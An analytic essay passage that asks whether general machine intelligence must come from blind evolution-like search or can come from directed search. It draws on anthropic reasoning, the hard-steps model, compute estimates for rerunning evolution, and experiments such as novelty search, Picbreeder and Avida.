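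Only the argument from repetition favours an undesigned machine. If intelligence is easy to find, that should encourage someone who writes a mind by hand as much as someone who breeds one. The argument from difficulty also depends on how good engineers are compared with evolution, which we cannot learn from evolution alone. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, notes that because people can plan and use theories, they mastered fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, all of which are hard for evolution. He therefore treats evolution's success as an upper limit on how hard a problem is. Even that limit is useful only if human intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve, which both arguments assume.

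### A success that every observer sees

Shulman and Bostrom explain why the evolution of intelligence on Earth is weak evidence that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve. In one possible case, a smooth path of small improvements leads from simple nervous systems to human brains, and intelligence appears on most planets with life. In another, which they call "Hard Intelligence", workable designs are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produces it. Even one success would then be likely only in a universe vastly larger than the part astronomers can see. Yet in both cases, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved.

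This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because observers can find themselves only where observers exist. Shulman illustrates it with sonar, which bats evolved. It is reasonable to infer that sonar is not ridiculously hard to evolve, because people could easily have found themselves on a planet without it. The same inference doesn't work for intelligence, because people could not have found themselves on a planet where it had never evolved.

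Philosophers disagree about how to correct for the effect. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from all the observers in some group, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption, they should also treat their own existence as evidence for theories on which more observers exist.

Shulman and Bostrom show the difference with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone wakes up and learns she is in one of the first ten rooms. Everyone is in those rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails. Under self-sampling, she should think heads a hundred times as likely as tails. Under self-indication, tails starts with a hundredfold advantage because it creates a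 hundred times as many people. Learning that she is in one of the first ten rooms cancels that advantage, so she should think heads and tails equally likely.

The self-indication assumption overwhelmingly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily over Hard Intelligence. If intelligence evolves on most planets with life, there are about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us as under Hard Intelligence, so the assumption multiplies the odds of the easy case by that factor. Biological evidence that favoured Hard Intelligence by a factor of a trillion trillion would hardly change the result. The assumption does not favour the easiest evolution imaginable, because Earth took 4.5 billion years to produce people and they see no aliens. An intermediate difficulty may fit those observations better.

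But the same reasoning leads to too much certainty. Under self-indication, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. Shulman and Bostrom accept that drawing such strong conclusions about the world almost without looking at it may seem objectionable.

Self-sampling has no such effect. In both the easy case and the hard case, every evolved civilisation finds that evolution produced it, so this fact favours neither. Someone who reasons this way has to look for facts about life on Earth that could have been different even if people still existed.

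### Clever animals on other branches

Observers can exist only if intelligence evolved in their own ancestors, but their existence does not require crows to be clever. The separate evolution of complex learning in several groups of animals outside the human line is therefore evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, and this selection effect does not bias it.

Shulman and Bostrom put the last common ancestor of people and octopuses at least 560 million years back, and describe it as a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. The human line separated from that of crows about 300 million years ago and from that of elephants about 100 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless use tools and have good memories. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. If getting from a worm's nervous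 system to abilities like these took extraordinary luck, it would be very surprising for it to have happened several times.

All these animals could still have inherited the same lucky trait. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages and differ greatly in structure, but they all use proteins called opsins and share control genes that the common ancestor already had. The worm may similarly have had some obscure feature that almost never evolves and that later made large brains possible. The lucky trait could also be the nervous system itself, which Shulman and Bostrom say evolved only once.

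A crow's brain might also be a dead end. Nobody can extend a chess program's methods into general intelligence, and the same might be true of whatever makes crows clever. No branch of life but ours has produced a species that builds telescopes. Crows and octopuses would be as clever as they are even if the step from clever animals to people took extraordinary luck.

The lack of a second technological species is weaker evidence that human-like intelligence rarely evolves than it appears, because the first such species may prevent others. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) suggests that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our close relatives before one species took over the niche and drove the rest to extinction. It also reports that anthropologists struggle to find any single trait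 that explains human technology and is unique to humans. Tool use, problem solving, communication and learned traditions all occur in other animals to a lesser degree. That fits a gradual path to human intelligence, but the combination of these traits could still be rare.

### How many lucky steps

The dates of evolution's main achievements provide another kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that people had taken about half the Sun's lifetime to appear. Biologists have no estimate of how long intelligent life usually takes to evolve, but it would be a coincidence if that time were close to the Sun's lifetime. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, people should have found themselves on a younger Earth. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer than the Sun lasts, so most planets run out of time first, and intelligence tends to appear late on the few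 where it evolves.

He supposed that the delay comes from a small number of "hard steps". Carter's *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines these as essential random events whose typical waiting time is long compared with the time available. Most planets never get through them. If n such steps have to happen in order, and step i has a small constant chance λᵢ of happening per unit of time, the probability of completing them all by time t is approximately

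P(t) ≈ λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × tⁿ/n!

The values of λ determine how rare success is. But among planets that succeed before their habitable period T ends, the share that had finished by time t is (t/T)ⁿ, where n is the number of hard steps. This share does not depend on λ, so we can learn something from the timing of a success about how many hard steps there were, but almost nothing about how hard they were.

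The economist Robin Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, explains this with locks. Someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the hardest three would take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In the rare attempts that succeed, those three locks all take about the same time, because attempts where one took longer ran out of time. Even a lock that would normally take a million years would open in 12 to 18 minutes in a successful attempt.

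Earth will probably stay habitable for only about another billion years, so people appeared roughly 80% of the way through its habitable period. On average, the last of n hard steps comes n/(n + 1) of the way through that period, so four steps fit best. With seven steps, only 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the planets that completed them all would have done so as early as Earth did. The same formula gives about 1% for twenty steps and one in five billion for a hundred. If the model is right, evolution therefore cannot have needed hundreds of very unlikely steps.

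The evolution of intelligence could still have needed one enormous stroke of luck. If that luck was in evolving cells or photosynthesis, it is irrelevant to engineers, who already have computers and do not have to evolve either. Shulman and Bostrom infer from the model that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. That limits the likely number of recent obstacles, but a single one with odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would be enough to make intelligence hopelessly hard to evolve.

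Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They compared eight published lists of candidates, and every list included the origins of life and of human beings. Other popular candidates were oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells and multicellular animals. Researchers usually pick these because each seems to have happened only once. But extinction may have removed other lineages that took the same step, or the first lineage to take it may have filled the available space and kept later ones out.

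Mills and colleagues attribute the late arrival of people to changes in the Earth. People need air with at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere has reliably had that much only for about the last 400 million years. For the first 91% of Earth's history, people could not have survived, however quickly evolution worked. Carter had found it hard to think of a reason why an easy process would be so delayed, and the lack of oxygen is a plausible one. Mills and colleagues claim to have found a testable alternative to his model, not to have refuted it.

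Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts the delays but keeps the model. He adds the total waiting time Δ, during which the environment was changing and no further hard step could occur. The expected time of the last step is then

(n × T + Δ)/(n + 1)

If T is 5.7 billion years and Δ is 1.5 billion, the arrival of humans after about 4.6 billion years gives n ≈ 2.7. Watson takes this to mean there were two or three hard steps, down from four. He counts the appearance of humans as one of them, because he sees no basic reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years.

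This last step matters most for AI, and oxygen explains only part of the delay. Oxygen had been high enough for some 400 million years before people appeared. If the first technological species crowds out its rivals, that can explain why there was no second one, but not why the first came so late. But a step that usually takes 400 million years is not hard in Carter's sense, because Earth has more time than that left. The dates are compatible with either a slow human step or an almost impossible one.

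Astronomers may be able to test part of this disagreement. Watson predicts that they will almost certainly not find planets with oxygen-rich atmospheres made by life, while Mills and colleagues expect such planets to be common. Finding one would suggest that photosynthesis is not a hard step, but astronomers would need to find signs of technology to learn how often oxygen-breathing animals evolve into engineers.

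### The price of running evolution again

Even if evolution was not especially lucky, people might lack the computing power to repeat it. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computation required by counting neurons. Selection has to test each candidate, and testing for intelligence plausibly means running the candidate's brain. They left out everything before the first nervous systems, because a computer runs on electricity and engineers don't need to evolve a metabolism for it.

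About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons. Shulman and Bostrom allowed ten times as many, 10²⁵, for all animals together. People hardly affect the total, because there were fewer than 10¹⁸ human neurons before farming.

The cost per neuron depends on how much detail matters. Very simple models of a neuron need about 1,000 FLOPS, and models that treat groups of neurons together might need a hundred to a thousand times less. A model of the neuron's electrical behaviour needs about 1.2 million FLOPS, and one that also represents its separate parts needs up to ten thousand times more. To compress a billion years of evolution into one year of computing, the computer has to run a billion times faster than life:

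speed = 10²⁵ neurons × FLOPS per neuron × 10⁹

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so multiplying the speed by that number gives the total computation.

| Model of a neuron | FLOPS per neuron | Speed needed to finish in a year | Total computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons treated in groups | 1 | 10³⁴ FLOPS | 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP |
| Very simple | 1,000 | 10³⁷ FLOPS | 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP |
| Electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ FLOPS | 4 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP |
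| Electrical behaviour in separate parts | 12 billion | 10⁴⁴ FLOPS | 4 × 10⁵¹ FLOP |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The top figure matches their inputs, but the bottom one appears to be a thousand times too low. Correcting it strengthens their conclusion that a century of progress would not be enough. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers were getting ten times faster every 6.7 years. At that rate, reaching 10³¹ FLOPS would take almost exactly a century, and reaching the corrected figure of 10³⁴ would take about 120 years.

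The researcher Ajeya Cotra later made a similar estimate by a simpler route. Her 2020 report forecast when companies would be able to afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with at least as much effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that she compared the cost of training with six biological quantities. One of them, the "evolution anchor", is all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. Cotra thought that a typical ancestor over that period was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, and performed about 10⁴ FLOPS. She assumed that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time, over roughly 10¹⁶ seconds:

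10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

This is close to the corrected low figure from Shulman and Bostrom, because both calculations put the world's nervous systems at about 10²⁵ FLOPS in total. The agreement is partly luck, since Cotra counted worms while Shulman and Bostrom mostly counted insects, and their figure is this low only under the neuron model that requires the least computation. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, note that Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 10% and that it serves as an upper bound.

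The Swiss writer Rolf Dobelli was more pessimistic. In a 2015 essay for Edge, an online magazine, he argued that truly alien machine thought could arise only through real evolution, without people choosing its goals. Evolution took about two billion years to get from complex cells to human thought, and it used much of the planet's living matter. Dobelli imagined covering the globe with 10³⁰ computer chips the size of cells and letting them compete. He saw no reason why evolution in silicon should be more than a hundred or a thousand times faster than biological evolution, so he expected it to take roughly a million years.

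Dobelli's inputs give two million years at best, but the speed is the weaker part of his estimate. He reasoned that successful programs would eventually have to build more hardware, which means moving atoms, and admitted that nobody knows how much this would slow them down. Programs that compete for space on existing computers don't have that problem. Generations in Hillis's sorting experiment took a few milliseconds. Dobelli also counted every cell, whereas Shulman and Bostrom counted only neurons. If each of his chips ran at 10¹¹ FLOPS, roughly the speed of an ordinary processor at the time, a million years of evolution would use about 3 × 10⁵⁴ FLOP, nearly a thousand times their highest figure. He expected deliberately designed AI to stay within narrow domains, which has turned out to be wrong.

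Training one of today's most capable models takes something like 10²⁶ FLOP, which is less than any of these estimates and a million billion times less than Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ for evolution. A computer running at 10²¹ FLOPS, a hundred thousand times faster than the supercomputer Shulman and Bostrom used for comparison, could do 10²⁶ operations in about a day but would need three trillion years to do 10⁴¹.

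Animals evolved in a real world that nobody had to compute. In *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, Sempere (2022) objects that Cotra's estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate such a world. A reply in the forum discussion of his essay calculates that using as much computation for the surroundings as for the brains would leave each worm only 10,000 FLOPS for its physics and graphics. Giving every worm the equivalent of a proper graphics card would take ten million times more computation, or about 10⁴⁸ FLOP in all. The commenter did not think the worms mattered much, and calculated that the original amount of computation could provide near-photorealistic surroundings for ten billion creatures of human size.

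No one knows how detailed a simulation of evolution would have to be. Ahuja and Schmidt cite an estimate of 10⁶⁰ FLOP for simulating the whole Earth at the level of molecules. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that anyone would need such realism, since an artificial world that rewarded abstract reasoning could select for it more efficiently than nature did.

The need for luck would also increase the computation required. If only one planet in a thousand produces intelligence, people should expect to rerun evolution about a thousand times. Ahuja and Schmidt report a suggestion that selection effects could raise Cotra's figure by up to a factor of a million, to 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Under Hard Intelligence, the expected requirement would be about 10¹⁰⁴¹ FLOP, which no improvement in computers would make feasible.

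People could also need far less computation if they avoided evolution's waste, since much of natural selection goes toward traits such as resistance to parasites. Shulman and Bostrom say the saving could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude for all anyone knows. Getting from 10⁴¹ to 10²⁶ FLOP would take 15. That is possible, but people would have to achieve it by improving the search, and the more they improve it, the less it resembles the blind process that produced them. Repeating evolution literally is far beyond human means, so the fourth premise, that such processes are within human means, is false for blind search on that scale.

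### What today's models inherited

Language models learn from human writing, so the training figures don't show that people have found a way to do evolution's work with a million billion times less computation. Evolution had shaped the writers' brains for hundreds of millions of years, and the writers recorded knowledge that earlier generations had worked out. A model can therefore learn arithmetic from textbooks without having to invent numbers.

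Cotra's "lifetime anchor", a comparison with a single human life, shows how misleading such a figure can be. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOPS, it performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 32 years, or roughly a hundredth of what it takes to train a leading model. That total understates the computation needed to produce general intelligence from nothing, because it leaves out the selection over countless ancestors that shaped the baby's genome. A language model's training compute similarly leaves out what went into producing the text it learns from.

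About a hundred billion people have ever lived. If each used a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOPS for 10⁹ seconds, then by a rough calculation humanity has performed about 10³⁵ FLOP, a billion times more than it takes to train one of today's models. Most of that thinking left no written trace, and much of the rest was repetition. But the writing that survives contains results that people found by long trial and error, and a model can learn them without repeating the search.

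Trained models are in one way better evidence than evolution, because people would have been here to see AI research fail. Its success is therefore not subject to the selection effect that makes human origins hard to interpret. That success is good evidence that a machine can acquire general abilities from the record of human thought without extraordinary luck, but much weaker evidence about how hard it was to produce the first minds that could leave such a record.

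A cleaner test would be to start with random programs or networks in a simulated world and see whether general intelligence appeared. The test would use no human text, human examples or tasks chosen to teach particular skills. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, but people gave it the rules and an exact definition of winning. The soups of random programs came closer to starting from nothing, and the programs in them evolved the ability to copy.

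## Whether directed search beats blind search

If a blind process could produce general intelligence, people who steered a similar process could probably produce it sooner. This is the main objection to the argument that machine intelligence will not be designed. People who make this objection accept that nobody can write a mind down from theory and that some kind of search has to find one, but they point out that the search can be directed. In a directed search, people choose a goal and a method, and an automatic procedure finds a system that meets the goal. A blind search has only random variation and selection, with no foresight and without intelligence as its target. People who run a directed search can also use variation and selection, along with anything else they know, so they should succeed sooner unless what they add makes the search worse.

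### A hidden string of 100 bits

A guessing game shows roughly how much the additions help. A player has to find a hidden string of 100 bits, each a zero or a one. After every guess, the player learns how many bits are right, but not which ones.

A player who ignores the score and guesses whole strings at random will need about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, tries on average. At a billion guesses a second, that would take 40 trillion years.

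A second player uses mutation and selection. This player starts with a random string, about half of which will be right, and makes copies in which each bit has a 1% chance of flipping. A copy replaces the original if it scores at least as well. When k bits are still wrong, the chance that a copy corrects exactly one of them and changes nothing else is

k × 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ k/270

When k bits are wrong, the next correction therefore takes about 270/k tries, which is five or six for 50 wrong bits and 270 for one. All 50 corrections together take about 1,200 tries. The real average is a little lower because a copy sometimes corrects two bits at once.

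A third player flips the first bit, keeps the change if the score goes up, reverses it if the score goes down, and moves on to the second bit. This takes 100 tries.

Selection shortened the search by a factor of about 10²⁷, and the third player's method shortened it by only another factor of ten. This gives some support to those who expect a blind process to succeed, because evolution also has selection. The third player also had to know that each bit adds to the score separately, which is knowledge that evolution does not require.

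Both of the faster methods depend on partial credit. If players learned only whether the whole string was right, nobody could do much better than guessing. Ashby had likewise found that searching for an answer with a thousand components is hopeless unless the searcher can settle each component separately.

### Gradients against mutations

In a neural network the factor is far larger than ten. A large network can have a trillion parameters, rather than 100 bits. Nudging them one at a time to learn which way each should move would take a trillion runs of the network. Gradient descent gets the same information with about as much computation as three runs.

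It can do this because a network is a chain of simple operations. The computer first runs an example forward through the layers and stores what every unit produced. It then works backward from the error. If a quantity z affects the error E only through a later quantity y, then

∂E/∂z = ∂E/∂y × ∂y/∂z

and if z affects several later quantities, the computer adds up their contributions. It has already calculated ∂E/∂y by the time it reaches z, so each layer reuses the results from the layer after it. A single backward pass, which takes about twice as much work as the forward one, gives the direction for every parameter at once.

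Mutation has to find a good direction by sampling. Let θ be the angle between a random change to all N parameters and the direction that lowers the error fastest. On average cos²θ is 1/N, so with a trillion parameters nearly all of the change is perpendicular to that direction. On the simplest error surface, a bowl that curves equally in every direction, the best possible step along a random line removes a fraction cos²θ of the error, while the best step along the gradient removes all of it. Mutation then needs roughly N trials to make the progress of one gradient step.

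Real error surfaces are more complicated, and many parameters hardly matter, so the actual gap is smaller than a factor of a trillion. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI trained networks to play Atari games by random variation and needed only three to ten times as much data as a leading gradient method. But in games the gradient method has to sample too, because nobody can calculate how the score would change if the player pressed a different button. When the task is predicting text, the computer can calculate the gradient directly, so the gradient method's advantage over random variation is likely to be much greater.

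Gradients give only the best direction from where the network already is, and they exist only for quantities that change smoothly. Developers can't use a gradient to decide whether to add another kind of layer, for instance, so they still settle such questions by judgement and trial.

### What natural selection wastes

Natural selection gets even less information from each trial than the mutating player did. An animal's life yields one result, the number of its offspring, which depends on thousands of genes as well as on weather, disease and luck. An engineer who finds an improvement can copy it, but a new mutation that raises the expected number of offspring by 1% has only about a 2% chance of spreading through a large population. Otherwise it disappears by chance, usually within a few generations.

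Animals also lose most of what they learn when they die. A crow that learns to bend a wire into a hook does not pass the skill on genetically. When developers train a neural network, each step starts from the parameters that the last step produced, and they can copy the finished network as often as they like.

Evolution also cannot start again. In a giraffe, the nerve that controls the voice box runs down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and comes back up, a detour of several metres. This route made sense in fish, which have no neck, and every small change since then has had to leave a working animal. Engineers can scrap a failed design, or build ten versions that do not work to find out why.

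Evolution's greatest inefficiency as a search for intelligence is that it did not select for intelligence itself. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and an intelligent animal that starves before reproducing does not pass on its intelligence. Developers can supply the electricity a system needs and select for reasoning alone. They can also test a candidate system in seconds, whereas each test in evolution took as long as an animal needed to grow up.

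### Steering that made a search worse

An early attempt at machine learning shows that directing a search can make it slower. In 1958 Richard Friedberg of IBM described a simulated machine meant to write its own programs, each 64 instructions long. It kept two candidate instructions for each of the 64 places. A learning procedure counted how often each candidate had taken part in a successful run, preferred the one with the better record, and occasionally replaced one at random. The tasks were trivial, such as copying a single bit from one place to another. The machine learned some of them, but in 1961 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky reported that it had taken about a thousand times longer than picking programs at random.

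Friedberg's machine gave credit to instructions one at a time, much as the third player did with bits. But an instruction's value depends on the others around it, and one that is essential in one program may ruin another. A wrong assumption about the problem was worse than no assumption. The objection therefore holds only if people can also tell when their steering is not working. Friedberg and his colleagues could tell, because they compared their machine with random choice. Other researchers went on to use methods that suited the problem better.

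Both engineers and evolution have produced flyers. AI Impacts, a research group, compared the energy efficiency of albatrosses and butterflies with that of nine flying machines. Measured by mass times distance per unit of energy, the best animal was two to eight times as efficient as the best machine. Measured by distance per unit of energy, the best animal was 60 to 190 times as efficient, but this measure favours light flyers such as butterflies.

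Engineers have not beaten evolution at efficient flight, but they have had little more than a century, while evolution has had hundreds of millions of years. In that short time they have built machines that carry hundreds of people across an ocean, which no animal can do. Something similar may hold for thinking. Engineers may need a long time to match the brain's efficiency, since it runs on about 20 watts. But the argument is about which route produces general intelligence first, and an inefficient machine would still count.

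### When aiming at the goal blocks the way

Some researchers reply that directing a search toward an ambitious goal hinders it. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argue in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* that the more ambitious a goal is, the less a searcher can learn from measuring progress toward it. Clune (2019) repeats their example in *AI-GAs*, in which someone tries to breed human intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that do best on IQ tests. Every bacterium fails, so the breeder has no basis for choosing among them.

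A goal can also be deceptive, meaning that candidates which score better lead to a dead end. The path to the goal may run through stepping stones, which are intermediate results that make a later one reachable whether or not they resemble it. For example, the microwave oven came out of work on radar. Clune points out that rewarding engineers for devices that heated food a little faster each year would not have produced it.

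Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on a simulated robot in a maze. The robot had six sensors for nearby walls and four that showed roughly where the goal was, and a small neural network steered it. An evolutionary program called NEAT bred the networks, starting with very simple ones and gradually adding units and connections. In the ordinary version of the experiment, a network scored better the closer its robot was to the goal when time ran out. In the other version, which they named novelty search, the goal did not affect the score at all. A network did well if its robot ended up far from where other robots had ended up:

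novelty of x = average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours

Here x is the robot's final position. The neighbours are the final positions of robots in the current population and of earlier robots that were unusual when they appeared.

The harder of the two mazes had dead ends that came close to the goal. The researchers ran each method 40 times, with up to 250,000 robots in each run. Rewarding closeness to the goal solved the maze in 3 runs, and choosing parents at random solved it in 4. Novelty search solved it in 39, after testing about 35,000 robots on average. In the easier maze, novelty search and rewarding closeness both always succeeded, but novelty search was three times as fast.

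The result shows that searching for a goal can work worse than searching without one, but novelty search was not entirely aimless. Lehman and Stanley counted only the robot's final position as behaviour, and a maze has a limited number of places to end up. When they removed two of the outer walls, robots could be novel by wandering off into empty space, and novelty search solved the maze in just 5 runs out of 100. Rewarding closeness to the goal solved it in 2. A person who knew the maze could also have fixed the original score by measuring distance along the corridors instead of through the walls.

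The space of possible minds has no known limits. Anyone searching it by rewarding novelty would first have to decide which differences between minds are interesting, and that requires some idea of what they are looking for.

### Pictures that nobody could breed on purpose

A website called Picbreeder provided a richer test. Visitors saw 15 abstract images, chose the ones they liked as parents, and got a new generation. Other visitors could carry on from any published image. A small network produced each image by taking the position of each point and returning its shade, and NEAT varied the networks. One line of descent went from a crescent to something like a doughnut, then a dish, and after 74 generations a convincing skull, although nobody in that line had been trying to breed one.

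Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, used six of the images as targets. They kept the same NEAT software and kind of network, but a computer now chose the parents by how closely each image matched the target. Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 images per generation instead of 15.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Connections in the original network | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations when successful | Average connections when successful |
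|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 5 | 14 | 3,774 | 23 |
| Crescent | 12 | 7 | 11 | 3,500 | 26 |
| Eye | 12 | 16 | 1 | 4,840 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 12 | 0 | – | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 75 | 0 | – | – |
| Skull | 74 | 57 | 0 | – | – |

The lineage that led to the skull involved about 1,100 images (74 × 15), whereas each failed attempt to reproduce it went through 4.5 million. Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate way of comparing images would not have helped, because the early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye and would have been rejected even more firmly.

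But the comparison leaves out most of the work that went into Picbreeder. People bred thousands of other images there, and the skull stands out only because someone noticed it afterwards. Woolley and Stanley say that even a person could hardly breed it again from scratch, and they suggest judging such a system by whether it keeps producing interesting things, not by whether it can produce a particular one. It therefore matters a great deal whether general intelligence is more like the skull, a single target, or more like an interesting picture, which can take many forms, and Picbreeder cannot show which.

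Picbreeder wasn't blind either. Its process was closer to dog breeding than to natural selection, because its users already knew what faces and skulls look like and could see promise in a blob that no formula would have scored highly.

The failures also have as much to do with mutation as with having a target. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to target the same skull, and it reproduced the image almost perfectly. They first had to rearrange the original network into regular layers, because training failed on the irregular wiring that NEAT had produced. But once the search could calculate which way to adjust each parameter, it easily reached a target that 20 runs of mutation had missed.

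### Rewards along the way

The third experiment used Avida, a simulated world in which short computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) gave extra processing time to programs that could carry out any of nine logical operations on numbers. The programs had to build these operations from NAND, their only logical instruction. Researchers measure the complexity of each operation by the smallest number of NANDs it requires (*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, a later Avida study). The number ranges from one for the simplest operations to five for the hardest, EQU, which checks bit by bit whether two numbers agree.

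Lenski and colleagues ran 50 populations with rewards for all nine operations, and EQU evolved in 23 of them. In another 50, only EQU earned a reward, and it evolved in none. The successful populations reached EQU by different routes, and no single simpler operation was essential. Some of the mutations that led to EQU were harmful when they first appeared. In one lineage, the program lost about half its fitness in the step just before it acquired EQU.

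As in the 100-bit game, credit for partial success lets a search reach something that would otherwise take impossible luck. But the researchers supplied that credit. They knew that complex logical operations can be built from simpler ones, and they set rewards that rose with difficulty. The experiment shows that mutation and selection can build something complicated. It is not evidence that a similar series of rewarded steps leads to general intelligence, or that such a series would exist unless somebody built it.

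The three experiments do show that resemblance to a distant goal can be a terrible guide. Developers of language models mostly avoid this problem because, at least at first, they train on predicting text rather than directly on a measure of general intelligence, and small gains in prediction are measurable from the start. A network that has learned only which words are common already predicts better than a random one, and it improves again when it learns which words go together, then some grammar, then some facts. Broad ability appears along the way, so the search is still directed, but toward a nearer goal. The experiments don't show whether anyone could have had good reasons to pick that goal in advance, because they concern the search inside the computer and not the one that researchers carry out.

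### Letting the search design more

A search can also take over more of the decisions that people make. Clune contrasts two paths to general AI. In the first, which he calls the manual path, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence, such as memory, attention and ways of exploring, and then work out how to combine them. Each block may involve training, so the manual path is broader than writing a mind by hand. Clune lists dozens of candidate blocks and suspects that many more remain to be found. Combining them would be even harder, because a block that works well with some others may fail with the rest. He thinks this work might take a team as large as the Apollo programme's, and research groups are not organised that way.

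The alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, which learns as much as possible for itself. One part would search for network structures, another would search for learning methods, and a third would produce the environments in which the learners practise. Clune considers the third part the hardest and the least studied. A program that plays football against itself can become very good at football, but it will never write poetry, because nothing in its world has to do with poetry. He therefore wants algorithms that keep inventing new worlds and tasks, in an order that suits what the learner can already do.

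Clune thought this path more likely to reach general AI first, though he was highly uncertain. His main evidence resembles Sutton's bitter lesson. Computer vision researchers first tried to program everything, then designed the features by hand and let the machine learn how to use them. From about 2012 they let it learn the features too, which improved the results. Clune also hopes to imitate what made evolution succeed without repeating all its computation.

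So far neither path has won in the form Clune described. The leading systems use a few designs that people invented, repeated on an enormous scale, rather than hundreds of separately discovered parts, and they learn the rest in training. That supports his belief in learning over hand-building. But people still chose the structure and the learning method, and the systems could practice on existing human writing, so no algorithm had to generate an environment for them. Clune expected the manual path to give better results in the near to middle term, so his prediction about the longer run is still open, especially now that AI systems do part of the research themselves.

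One piece of his programme has since had a clear success. Reinforcement learning relies on an update rule that determines how the network changes after each experience. Experts traditionally work these rules out by hand. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) used a computer to find one. They replaced the equations with a second neural network, the meta-network, whose output determined how a learner should change. At first its parameters were random, so the rule was useless. A large population of learners then used the rule, each in its own environment, and the computer calculated how a small change in the meta-network would have affected their performance.

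The researchers found the first version of the rule by training on 57 Atari games, then tested it unchanged on other sets of games. They found a second version by training on more varied environments. On several difficult tests, the discovered rules beat the best existing ones or came close, including in games not used in the discovery. Performance improved as the researchers added environments. The rule also uses predictions that nobody had specified, some of which anticipate large rewards or how undecided the learner's future choices will be.

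Nobody designed this rule the way experts designed the traditional ones, but that does not count in favour of blind search, because people still directed the search. The researchers wanted a better learning rule, chose the games, defined success, and followed gradients to improve both the learners and the rule.

### Whether the route leaves a mark

Even if directed search produces machine intelligence first, the result might be worse. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility with their two skull images, which look the same but come from very different networks. In the Picbreeder network, symmetry appears in the early layers and both halves of the face depend on the same parameters. Changing a single parameter opens the mouth smoothly or makes the skull wink. In the trained network, symmetry appears only in the final layer, and changing any one parameter smears the picture. They call this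 a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network handles one idea in several disconnected places, and entangled because things that should be independent interfere with one another.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same defect. As a hint, they report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got the total wrong in all three when the objects were three chickens, two ducks and four geese. A model with a single procedure for adding would get the same total whatever the objects were. Newer models rarely make such mistakes, but Kumar and colleagues answer that the defect could still be there behind correct output, as it was in a network that drew a perfect skull. They say it would matter most at the edges of human knowledge, where there is little data.

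One image is weak evidence about a system with a trillion parameters, and the researchers say that it comes from a toy domain and do not claim that Picbreeder's method is better. They also think the cause may be training toward a single fixed target rather than gradient descent itself. AI's recent results in mathematics are hard to reconcile with a severe handicap at the edges of knowledge. Cammarata's finding that most neurons in a large model have one main meaning seems to answer only part of the worry, because a model could have many such neurons and still keep five separate procedures for addition.

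A follow-up paper, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026), suggests that poor internal organisation is partly to blame for catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old abilities when they learn new ones. In the simplest experiment, networks represented the function y = |x|, whose graph is a V. The researchers repeatedly retrained each network to make the V steeper and then to restore it, showing it only the right-hand side, and afterwards checked the left. A network built by hand so that one parameter controlled both slopes could change and restore them together. Networks trained in the usual way forgot substantially more of the left side, and the researchers found a similar difference with Picbreeder images.

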